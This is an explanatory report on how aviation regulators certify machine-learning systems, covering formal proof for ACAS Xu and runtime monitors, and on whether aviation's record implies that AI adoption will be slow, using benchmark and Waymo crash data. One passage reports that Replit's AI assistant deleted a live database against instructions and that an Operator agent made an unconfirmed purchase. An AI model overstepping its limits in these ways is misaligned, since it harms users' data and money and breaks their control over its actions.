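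Kyle Ford of Collins told the same conference that he saw no need to reinvent assurance. A trained network is frozen before it goes on the aircraft, so the same input always gives the same output, and engineers can judge it by its behaviour like any other equipment. He is right that a frozen network is repeatable, but the hard part is anticipating the inputs it will receive. The A330's flight computers on Qantas 72 were also repeatable, and they pitched the aircraft down in response to an input nobody had anticipated. By contrast with Ford, the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

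### Europe writes the framework first

EASA began with a general framework and intended to approve applications once the framework existed. It sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people, as EASA (2026) explained to Asian and Pacific regulators in September. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| EASA level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting safety reports by subject |
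| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggesting a cruising altitude |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Taxiing while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A drone flying unsupervised |

The level numbers are separate from the letters A to E, which classify software by how much harm an error could do. A Level 1 system that only advises the pilot could still need a letter with strict requirements if bad advice were dangerous.

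EASA's working guidance is a March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It is not binding, but EASA can apply its objectives to individual projects through special conditions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will for now accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and no learned component at software level A or B, the levels for functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. According to the concept paper, high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards older, knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules.

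EASA is proposing formal rules in two stages. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act and sets general requirements for trustworthy AI in every branch of aviation. The second will fit those requirements into existing aviation law. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including the one that governs low-visibility approaches. The second proposal was due in 2026, according to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). As of 10 September 2026, EASA had neither published it nor responded to comments on the first, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

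In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 for the first time, including operations with no human user present. It also adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards.

### The United States learns from projects

The FAA started with individual applications. It first released its roadmap in August 2024, according to an FAA (2024) presentation to its research advisers. In the roadmap, the FAA expects the existing safety rules, including those that set failure conditions, to be adequate for learned systems, but accepts that the software guidance is not.

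The roadmap's most important distinction is between "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can assess a fixed network once, before it flies. They can use data collected in service to train a better version, but that version needs its own assessment. If a system changed in flight, each change would create a new, unassessed version, so the FAA treats such systems as a subject for research and suggests they might need new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification.

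The FAA wants companies to gain experience where a failure would do little harm, such as in experimental aircraft, small drones and minor functions on larger aircraft. It also rejects some of the language in EASA's 2024 guidance, which discusses "human-AI teaming". The FAA holds that AI cannot be a copilot or part of the crew. It argues that pilots need to know how a system fails, and that calling the system a colleague suggests it fails as a person would and blurs the designer's responsibility.

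The FAA's early test case was a Collins system that recommends a fuel-efficient or otherwise optimal cruising level. Conventional software already did this, but with much more computation. Collins chose the task because it was low-risk. A bad recommendation has minor consequences, and the pilot decides whether to follow it, so the system needed only software level D. Collins described the network, the conditions in which it would work, the training data and the test results. After more than a year of discussion, the FAA approved an issue paper, which records how an applicant will show compliance on a novel point but does not by itself certify a product.

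### A standard that keeps slipping

Manufacturers in both regions would prefer a single accepted method, like the one DO-178C provides for conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, formed a joint committee in 2019 to produce one. The draft is called both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the draft's status to the FAA.

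The first edition of the standard covers only frozen networks trained on labelled examples, up to software level C. Engineers must carry out the normal hazard assessment, and if it gives a level stricter than C, they cannot use the standard. A ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date.

| Work | Purpose | Latest known position |
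|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | General AI requirements for aviation | Comments closed March 2026; responses pending in September |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds Level 3 and more techniques | Comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| EASA second proposal | Fits the requirements into existing aviation rules | Planned for 2026; not published by 10 September |
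| FAA roadmap | Principles and research plan | First version August 2024; periodic updates planned |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Method of showing compliance | Draft in late October 2026; target 31 December |

The last entry comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which also lists supporting material and worked examples due by June 2027. The only item on the list about reinforcement learning is a study of what the standard lacks.

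### Operational domain and learning assurance

EASA replaces tracing code to requirements with learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the trained system performs well enough on new inputs. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft, developed the idea in a joint report.

A network that finds runways in a camera image could go through the process like this (the figures are invented):

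1. Engineers define the operational domain, for instance paved runways at least 20 metres wide, in daylight, with 5 kilometres of visibility, seen from within 3 kilometres.
2. They turn the domain into requirements for data. If they pick six factors, such as sun angle and runway surface, and divide each into five bands, there are 15,625 combinations. At 100 images each, they need about 1.6 million images with correct labels.
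3. They train the network on some of the images and keep others apart for testing. They record every step so that they can trace a delivered version to the data that produced it.
4. They measure the errors on the unseen images and calculate how much worse the network could be on new ones.
5. They freeze the network, convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
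6. They test the complete system in flight, then record its inputs and outputs in service to catch any decline.

Engineers call this the W-shaped process because its diagram puts a second V, for data and training steps, inside the usual V of design and testing.

The fourth step is the hardest. A guarantee about new inputs holds only if they resemble the test data, and judging that resemblance depends on the factors listed in step 2. A new runway marking, or a straight road beside the airport, can fall within the range for every factor and still be unlike anything in the data. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, told Evans's conference that proving the data represents the whole domain was hard but manageable. EASA (2024) published the results of MLEAP, a research project on representative data, performance on new inputs and robustness, which assessed methods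 and tools for the W-shaped process.

### What engineers proved about ACAS Xu

Testing checks a network's behaviour on a sample of inputs, while formal proof covers every input in a stated range. The best-known trial of formal proof in aviation involved ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision avoidance system that looks up its instructions in tables.

The tables used to choose which way a drone should turn to avoid another aircraft took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for the small certified computers on aircraft. In 2016 Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at Stanford University trained 45 neural networks to reproduce them. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. There is one network for each combination of the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks have about 600,000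 weights and take up less than 3 megabytes.

The compression is approximate. The system picks the instruction with the lowest expected cost, so when a left turn and a right turn have nearly equal costs, a small error in one can change the instruction from left to right. Testers cannot rule that out by sampling. Trying 100 values of each input would take 10 billion tests for each network and would still leave the values in between untested.

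Engineers can prove limits on a network's output because each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the output is a linear function of the input. Suppose a toy network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two units. One computes x − 0.5 and the other computes 0.8 − x, and a unit is off, giving zero, when its result is negative. The output is the sum of the two units, and engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1. When x is below 0.5, only the second unit is on, and the output is at most 0.8. When x is between 0.5 and 0.8, both are on, and the output is always 0.3. When x is above 0.8, only the first is on, and the output is at most 0.5. These three cases cover every possible x, including values nobody would have tested.

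An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so in principle it has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of settings, a number with 91 digits. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, also at Stanford, built a tool called Reluplex that splits a problem into cases only where it has to. They wrote ten properties and checked each on one or more of the networks. For all 42 networks on which they tried one property, the tool proved that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when a nearby aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Another property was that a network should keep or cancel a gentle left turn already in force when the vertical separation is large. The tool found inputs for which a network did neither. Some checks took hours and a few never finished.

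The tools have since improved a lot. The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard problem in a yearly contest between verification programs, and the best programs settle nearly all the checks within a couple of minutes. Other researchers have extended the proofs from a single output to a whole encounter, in which the aircraft move and the system produces a new output each second. Another group has used a collision avoidance system from the same family to practise defining an operational domain in the detail EASA asks for.

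Proof has gaps too, because it covers only the properties that somebody wrote down and applies to an idealised network. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard at MIT showed that tiny rounding errors in a real computer could make an image-recognition network violate a property that a tool had "proved".

ACAS Xu is also an unusually easy case because it has only five inputs and a table that already contains the right answers. A camera image has millions of inputs, and nobody can write a formula for the set of all images that show a runway. Engineers can prove that small changes to a particular image will not alter the answer, which is useful, but the proof does not cover very different images. The industry has not switched to the networks, and the ACAS Xu standard that RTCA published in 2020 still uses tables.

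### A simple monitor beside the network

Engineers can also pair the network with a conventionally written monitoring program that checks its output and takes over, or switches to a safe mode, if the output goes out of bounds. If the network gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those, a dangerous output gets through once in 10 million hours, which meets the limit for a hazardous condition. Meeting the catastrophic limit would take a monitor that misses only one in 100,000.

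The multiplication is valid only if the monitor can detect the network's errors independently. For a runway detector, the monitor could compare the camera's answer with satellite navigation, or check that the four corners the network found fit the runway width on the chart. The check is weakest at airports with no other guidance, where the camera is most valuable. A monitor that compares the network only with a second network trained on the same images would be open to the same kind of shared failure as the Munich 777, whose three receivers all followed one bad beam.

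A learned system also needs a safe fallback. In 2021 French researchers, some of them from Airbus, proposed a hybrid version of ACAS Xu that uses the networks where engineers have shown them to be safe and keeps part of the old table for the rest. This gives up some of the memory the networks saved, but a trustworthy answer is always available. A monitor on a landing system can order a go-around at 500 feet, but it can do little in the flare. If it hands control to a pilot who was not expecting it, the result could resemble Air France 447.

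Regulators disagree about how far a safety monitor can lower the assurance required of a learned component. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) says that a design with safety monitors built by traditional techniques can reduce the criticality of the AI inside it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a learned component's assurance level to be reduced just because the component is part of a larger system. If regulators gave full credit for monitors, a learned component could contribute to a critical function while meeting only level C, which the coming standard covers. Otherwise, manufacturers have to wait for methods that reach levels A and B.

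### What has flown and what has a certificate

Testing of vision-based landing aids is well ahead of approval. Daedalean's system uses a neural network to find the corners of the runway in a camera image, then calculates the aircraft's position with conventional geometry. The FAA and the company flew it together and published a report in 2022. Daedalean says the project aimed to see whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA and to assess the system as a backup to other navigation aids. Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* described the project as research to help shape certification requirements, so it did not lead directly to a product that pilots could use for landing.

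The company's other product, PilotEye, got closer. It uses cameras and a network to detect other aircraft, including those without a transponder, which TCAS cannot detect. Aerospace Testing International reported that PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172 at 2 miles. Two light aircraft approaching head-on at 110 knots each would cover that distance in about 28 seconds, which is about as much warning as TCAS gives at low altitude. The developers aimed for software level C.

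Daedalean's American partner, Avidyne, applied for approval in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reported that the company later expected a certificate by the end of 2024 or early 2025. By June 2025 the expected date was the end of that year, and regulators had finished two of four audits (AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025)). No certificate seems to have been announced since. In August 2025 Destinus, which makes unmanned aircraft, agreed to buy Daedalean and plans to use the technology in interceptors and cruise missiles as well as in civil aviation, according to Aerospace Testing International.

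Other projects are at the testing stage. Joby's autonomy system uses learned components for navigation without satellites, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, and conventional software for everything else. Durand said a Joby aircraft had stopped by itself for an unexpected object while taxiing. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* concluded in July 2026 that AI had not yet moved beyond decision support on airliners.

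Whether any learned system is already certified for a critical function depends partly on what counts as learned. The FAA's roadmap says that engineers used machine learning to develop the risk models in ACAS X, which Europe has approved for airliners. By that definition, a learned system may already tell airline pilots to climb or descend. But the ACAS X tables come from a traffic model and penalties that people wrote down, not from examples, and engineers can look up the instruction for any situation. For a network trained on data, the furthest publicly documented steps toward approval are the FAA's agreement on how Collins can show that its altitude adviser complies, and PilotEye's unfinished audits.

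## Does aviation's record imply that AI will need decades?

Collins and the FAA took more than a year to agree on how to show that even a low-risk altitude adviser complies with the rules. Some people expect AI to move at about that speed in all consequential work. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a widely discussed essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They draw mainly on driverless cars and on electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures. They discuss aviation only briefly, but aviation's records are good enough to test their argument in detail.

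### The argument for a slow loop

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve very quickly, but they expect slow progress in turning a method into a product that people rely on when mistakes have serious consequences. Developers release the product in limited conditions, study how it performs, improve it, and then release it in harder conditions. The game-playing program AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before.

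The two authors had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was using the doctor's diagnosis to predict the disease.

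In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they stress that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology keeps improving fast, because many of the limits lie outside it. In slides with the same title, Narayanan answers the question of how soon AI will transform society with "Over decades."

According to the essay, the aviation industry has held AI to its existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage adoption, mainly because regulators can penalise companies. Its source is *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a report by Will Hunt for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley. According to Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, Hunt interviewed practitioners and found the industry using AI for less critical jobs such as predicting maintenance and planning routes. He found little evidence that competition was overriding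 safety concerns. Airlines dislike any competition over safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus retracted it.

Hunt also linked the slow pace to certification, which delays returns on investment for companies that are often short of cash. His evidence shows that aviation keeps AI out of critical functions, which was still true in late 2026. It does not show how long a learned system would take to become reliable in those functions, because much of the wait has been for regulators to agree on how to check one.

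Aviation's history implies that AI will need decades only if several other things are true. High reliability must require service experience, which must build up slowly and be lost when the design changes. Consequential work must also need aviation's standard of reliability, and institutions must insist on that standard.

### Reliability without service experience

The faults behind Qantas 72 and the A320 recall support the case for service experience, because each was discovered only when an airliner carrying passengers pitched down.

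One objection is that AI can gain experience in a simulator. AlphaZero could learn from simulated games because the rules of a board game are exact. ACAS Xa's simulated encounters were only as realistic as the traffic model behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction, and apply their argument to work that is hard to simulate and in which errors have serious consequences.

A better objection is that aviation built its long safety record while passengers were already relying on the new systems. Regulators let Tridents land in thick fog long before the fleet had made enough landings to confirm that it met the safety target, and the A320 carried passengers with digital flight controls from its first day in service. The decades in aviation's history were therefore partly decades of use, and they do not show that people must wait that long before relying on a new system at all.

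However, regulators could approve the Trident early because engineers understood how each part worked and could calculate what would happen if it failed. Engineers mostly can't do this for a neural network, so a learned system may need a longer record before approval than the Trident did.

### How long a fleet needs

Under the 3/r rule, it takes 30 million accident-free landings to support the British autoland target of one accident in ten million. The table shows how long different fleets would need to make that many trials, and to match the roughly 50,000 that the Tridents had made by 1980.

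| Fleet | Trials per year | Time to reach 50,000 | Time to reach 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tridents, actual average, 1965–1980 | About 3,300 automatic landings | 15 years | About 9,000 years |
| 20 Tridents, each landing automatically five times a day (invented) | 36,500 | 16 months | About 820 years |
| All jet airliners, average for the decade to 2025 | About 28 million flights | About 15 hours | About 13 months |
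| 3,000 driverless taxis, 20 trips a day each (invented) | About 22 million trips | About 20 hours | About 16 months |

The first two rows show that the Tridents gathered experience slowly partly because crews seldom used the system. The whole fleet averaged about nine automatic landings a day. But the fleet was also so small that 20 Tridents would have needed eight centuries to gather enough experience, even if crews had used the system on every landing. That was out of reach in 1965, but a modern fleet can do it in about a year.

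The trials are not equivalent, though. The airliner row pools many designs, and experience with a 737 is weak evidence about an A350's software. The taxis would all run similar software in a few cities and pass the same junctions thousands of times, so their 22 million trips could include none in freezing rain.

The table also assumes that the taxi company already has 3,000 cars on the road. With 100 cars, it would need about 41 years to reach 30 million trips. If it doubled that fleet every year, it would need a little over five. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about this growth rate, because a company can expand only as fast as regulators and the public let it, and a serious crash can stop the expansion.

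Software that works through a screen can accumulate trials much faster, but the number of trials matters less than how many of them somebody checks. An AI assistant that handled 100 million requests a day would complete 30 million in about seven hours, without its developer knowing how many of the answers were wrong. Everyone aboard a plane notices if it lands beside the runway, but hospital staff don't automatically notice a sepsis case that a program failed to flag. It took an outside study to establish how many cases Epic's tool had missed.

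### Which delays belonged to the period

Almost 22 years passed between BLEU's first demonstration in July 1950 and the Trident's approval for Category IIIA in May 1972. Nearly 15 of those years came before any passengers were involved. Other work for the air force and a fatal crash delayed the unit for part of that time. The remaining seven years covered the staged approvals in airline service, which most closely match Narayanan and Kapoor's loop.

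Several of the causes belonged to the technology and the market of the time:

- Every extra channel meant another set of expensive electronics, whereas copying software costs almost nothing.
- Few airlines met enough fog to justify paying for the system, whereas AI products often have a large market from the start.
- Fleets were small, as the table shows.
- A correction usually meant changing equipment, while most of the A320s recalled in 2025 needed only a change of software.

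Other delays would probably recur with AI. Autoland went more than 20 years without joint European requirements, Europe took more than seven years to fully require the corrected TCAS after its standard was finished, and the standard for learned systems was still a draft seven years after work on it began. These delays came from consultation, negotiation and the time operators were given to comply, so faster computers would not have shortened them much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

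People also have to learn to work with the system. Pilots were still confusing autopilot modes decades after autopilots became reliable.

### A new model every few months

Downer argues that service experience is valuable only while designs stay much the same. AI models change much faster than aircraft designs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models that three companies released in a little over two years. OpenAI's models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5.

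When Airbus changes one function in a flight computer, its engineers can argue that the rest of the program is unchanged. Retraining a network can change weights throughout, so nobody can isolate the part that changed. Suppose the company with 3,000 taxis replaced its driving model every six months. Each version would make about 11 million trips, which could support a failure rate of one in 3.7 million at best, no matter how long the company operated.

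Developers can freeze a model for high-stakes uses and give up the improvements in newer ones, as airlines do when they fly a 20-year-old design. They can also replay every recorded incident through a new version overnight, which Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit could not do with a new autopilot. But if a new version of a self-driving system brakes where the old one did not, the recording no longer shows what the other drivers would have done.

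Some lessons also still apply when the model changes. Epic let its model use information that would not be available when it had to make its prediction, a mistake that anyone building a predictive tool can check for. Many of aviation's lessons are specific, as Downer argues, but the ban on catastrophic single failures and crew teamwork training apply to almost any airliner.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one type of network, the transformer, has dominated AI for most of the past decade, and they mention this as a possible sign that the field is stuck. It could also count as design stability in Downer's sense, but only weakly, because a network's behaviour depends heavily on its training as well as its structure.

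### Which standard applies

The number of trials needed depends on the standard of reliability, and much consequential work, including human driving, has never met aviation's. Roughly 36,500 people die on American roads each year, so automated cars that were only as safe as human drivers would leave the toll unchanged. A column in Communications of the ACM objects to this common goal because of those deaths, and argues that the car industry should learn from aircraft flight controls instead. The objection is stronger if the public is less willing to forgive a death caused by a machine.

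Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, which makes about one death per 90 million miles. By the 3/r rule, a company would need about 270 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse. If the 3,000 invented taxis averaged 5 miles a trip, they would cover that distance in two and a half years. (Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would expect three deaths over that distance, so to pass this test they would have to be considerably safer.)

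If each trip took 15 minutes, the same fleet would need about 550 years to support a claim of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The choice of standard therefore changes the wait by a factor of more than 200, far more than any plausible change in fleet size would.

Some work can tolerate even more mistakes because a person checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish systems that help a person from systems whose output takes effect directly. They argue that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite the mistakes because a human reviews the code. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working on its own. Garmin's emergency autoland is an exception to that rule, because it is meant for flights that have no working pilot.

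### What benchmark scores leave out

AI benchmarks mostly measure how often a model completes a task. The research organisation METR publishes a well-known measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR also publishes a time horizon for 80 per cent success. Both are useful for comparing models, but neither is close to the scale that aviation uses.

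A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time fails once in five attempts. To fail only once in ten million, its failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 2 million, which means halving about 21 times. That would take about seven years if the rate halved every four months, or 21 years if it halved every year. Nobody has shown that failure rates on a fixed task fall steadily over so wide a range.

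Longer time horizons do not close the gap quickly either. If a model's errors came at a constant rate, a 50 per cent time horizon of 10 hours would mean about one failure every 14 hours. One failure every 10 million hours would require a horizon of nearly 800 years.

These comparisons are unfair to AI in two ways. Benchmarks count every failure, while the aviation targets count only dangerous ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) are benign and a few are catastrophic. If one failure in 10,000 were catastrophic, a model with 80 per cent success would cause a catastrophe about once in 50,000 tasks, still 200 times as often as the autoland target allows. Benchmarks also score one model alone, like a single autopilot channel, but engineers can add independent checks. Three checks that each missed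 one error in 100 would reduce a 20 per cent failure rate to about one in 5 million, but only if they did not share the model's blind spots.

Benchmarks are also too small to show high reliability. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. One of their tests, in which agents handle airline customers' bookings and refunds, had 26 usable tasks, or 130 runs. A perfect score would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 43. The original test had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including some in the answer key. A test cannot measure a failure rate of one in ten million if its marking is wrong far more often than that.

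The study found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, although the newer models were much more accurate. It scored reliability by whether an agent gave consistent results, coped with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and correctly judged its chances of success. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. However, their confidence matched their results better than before, and the newest models broke the airline's rules much less often. The researchers used only two benchmarks, with one set-up for each, and relied on a language model to judge the violations, so the finding that reliability improved only slightly is tentative.

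Companies' demonstrations are even weaker evidence about failure rates. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's May 2026 claim that a team of its agents had built an operating system for about $900. They accepted that it added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods. But Google reported one successful run and did not clearly say how many attempts it had taken.

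### Who would enforce it

Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety standards to hold partly because unsafe companies fail commercially. In their account of driverless cars, Waymo moved cautiously and led on safety, Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause commercial success. So few companies can't establish that, but in each case a crash could be traced to a particular car and its maker.

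They contrast this with social media, where harm is hard to attribute and regulators have been slow. Much of AI's future work could resemble social media in this respect. Rabanser and colleagues list incidents in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase the user had not confirmed, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. None of these products needed the equivalent of a type certificate before release.

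Strong regulation does not guarantee safety either, as the 737 MAX showed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies in many industries, including early aviation, competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They also concede that AI could be adopted too quickly for regulators to act in time, though in 2025 they had seen no example of this in consequential work. If standards are weak, AI may enter such work much sooner than aviation's history suggests, but be less reliable than aviation automation.

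### A longer wait than aviation's, or a shorter one

Downer's theory could imply a longer wait. A field that redesigned its product every few months might never accumulate the experience that airliners have, because its experience would start to count only when its designs stabilized.

Learned systems also can't count on the military head start that fly-by-wire had. According to Gupta's summary, Hunt found that military avionics was even more conservative about automation than commercial avionics. Daedalean's buyer plans to use Daedalean's vision technology in weapons, though, which suggests that this may be changing.

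Downer's reasoning applies only at extreme levels of reliability, where tests cannot show whether a system is reliable enough. A company that needed to show a failure rate of one in 10,000 could do so with 30,000 well-chosen trials and repeat them for every new model. Much office and medical work probably needs reliability in that range, especially where a person can catch mistakes, so Downer's theory gives no reason to expect that AI will need decades to do such work reliably.

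*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the whole comparison with earlier technology is a mistake. It accepts that institutions adopt things slowly but attributes this to the institutions, not to AI. It argues that smartphones, internet search and social media, which spread in years, are better comparisons than personal computers. It also puts AI in a new category, because earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on their thoughts, while AI imitates the thinking. Even so, it calls Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

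The reply's best evidence of speed is programming, where it claims that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes about 90 per cent of its own code. Programmers can usually test code before using it and undo a bad change afterwards, which a pilot in the last seconds of a landing cannot do. The example is therefore strong evidence only for work in which mistakes are easy to find and reverse.

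AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, challenges the forecast more seriously. Its co-author Scott Alexander puts great weight on AI improving its own design, which could make past rates of progress a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better design cannot remove limits outside the system. The arithmetic above partly supports them, since a better model would not make 3,000 taxis cover more miles in a day or shorten a public consultation. But it might reduce the miles needed, by building more realistic simulators or finding faults that human engineers missed.

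Most of these limits also apply only to people who want to use AI responsibly. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

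## What does AI already in use show about the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow adoption is the driverless car. By late 2026 one company's cars had driven enough miles with nobody at the wheel to test their account against data. Medical software and chatbots are two more comparisons. American regulators review AI that counts as a medical device before hospitals can buy it, while chatbots went straight to the public.

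### Waymo's stages

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. Eleven years later it opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Britain's landing unit took nearly twice as long to go from its founding to the first Trident autoflare with passengers.

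| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Project begins |
| 2018 | California permits testing with no driver |
| 2020 | Public driverless service in Phoenix |
| 2022 to 2024 | San Francisco, Los Angeles, then Austin |
| November 2025 | Freeway trips begin in California |
| May 2026 | Waymo suspends freeway trips |
| Late June 2026 | Freeway trips start again |
| August 2026 | Wider service area in California |
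| 11 November 2026 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |

*Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California* (Billington, 2018) is the source for the 2018 permit, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* is the source for most of the freeway and service-area dates.

Waymo's driverless service grew quickly once it launched. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports about 4,000 vehicles and more than 500,000 paid trips a week.

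Waymo's stages resemble Categories I to III because it started in easier conditions and moved to harder ones as its record grew. When it failed on freeways, California barred it from them but still allowed it on city streets, much as an airline with a faulty autopilot channel goes back to a higher visibility limit. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its corrections work.

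But the landing categories rest on measured visibility, and roads have no such scale. A closed lane or a flooded dip can appear on a street that the permit allows. A crew that finds the fog too thick can fly to another airport, whereas a driverless car has to recognise the problem itself and then stop or ask a remote worker for advice.

Waymo also has no equivalent of an aircraft's type certificate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new vehicle technology in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Manufacturers certify their own vehicles. State permits are closer to operational approval. In August 2026, for example, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses transport in the state, accepted Waymo's updated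 passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

### Safer than human drivers, on the roads it uses

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers. It counts crashes regardless of fault and takes the human rate from police records for the same parts of the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Over that distance they were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers, and three that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58.

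Waymo's researchers have put earlier versions, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, through peer review. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises both. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. IIHS did its own count from federal crash reports.

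| Study | Driverless miles | What it counted | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo researchers, 2024 | 7.1 million | Injury crashes | 80% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes people would report to police | 68% |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82% |

The reduction in injury crashes hardly changed between the first row and the last, even though mileage grew 38-fold and the service spread to new cities. This is good evidence that the early result was not luck.

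Several objections to comparing Waymo with human drivers make little difference to the result. Drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure to allow for them, but the reduction would still be about 74 per cent without that correction. The Swiss Re study found 90 per cent fewer injury claims even when it compared Waymo with recent models, although critics quoted by Infobae argue that new cars with expensive sensors will always look good beside old ones. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, which leaves fewer people in the car to hurt. However, crashes that set off an airbag were also down by 82 per cent, and airbags go off in empty cars too.

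The San Francisco results are harder to explain. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes. These are different kinds of crashes, and Waymo also weights the figure for human drivers towards the busy streets where its cars drive most. Still, a gap that wide suggests that the estimated size of the benefit depends a good deal on the method, although both found fewer crashes.

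The comparison also covers only surface streets in the cities Waymo chose, none of which gets much snow. It leaves out freeways, where the regulator has intervened.

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare its death rate with that of American drivers. The 3/r rule requires 270 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven that far, but in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off, according to *Data*, a report on the Arizona news site Tucson.com. One death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles, whoever caused it. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach that total in 2027 if nobody else dies. Waymo says it has too few miles to report deaths separately.

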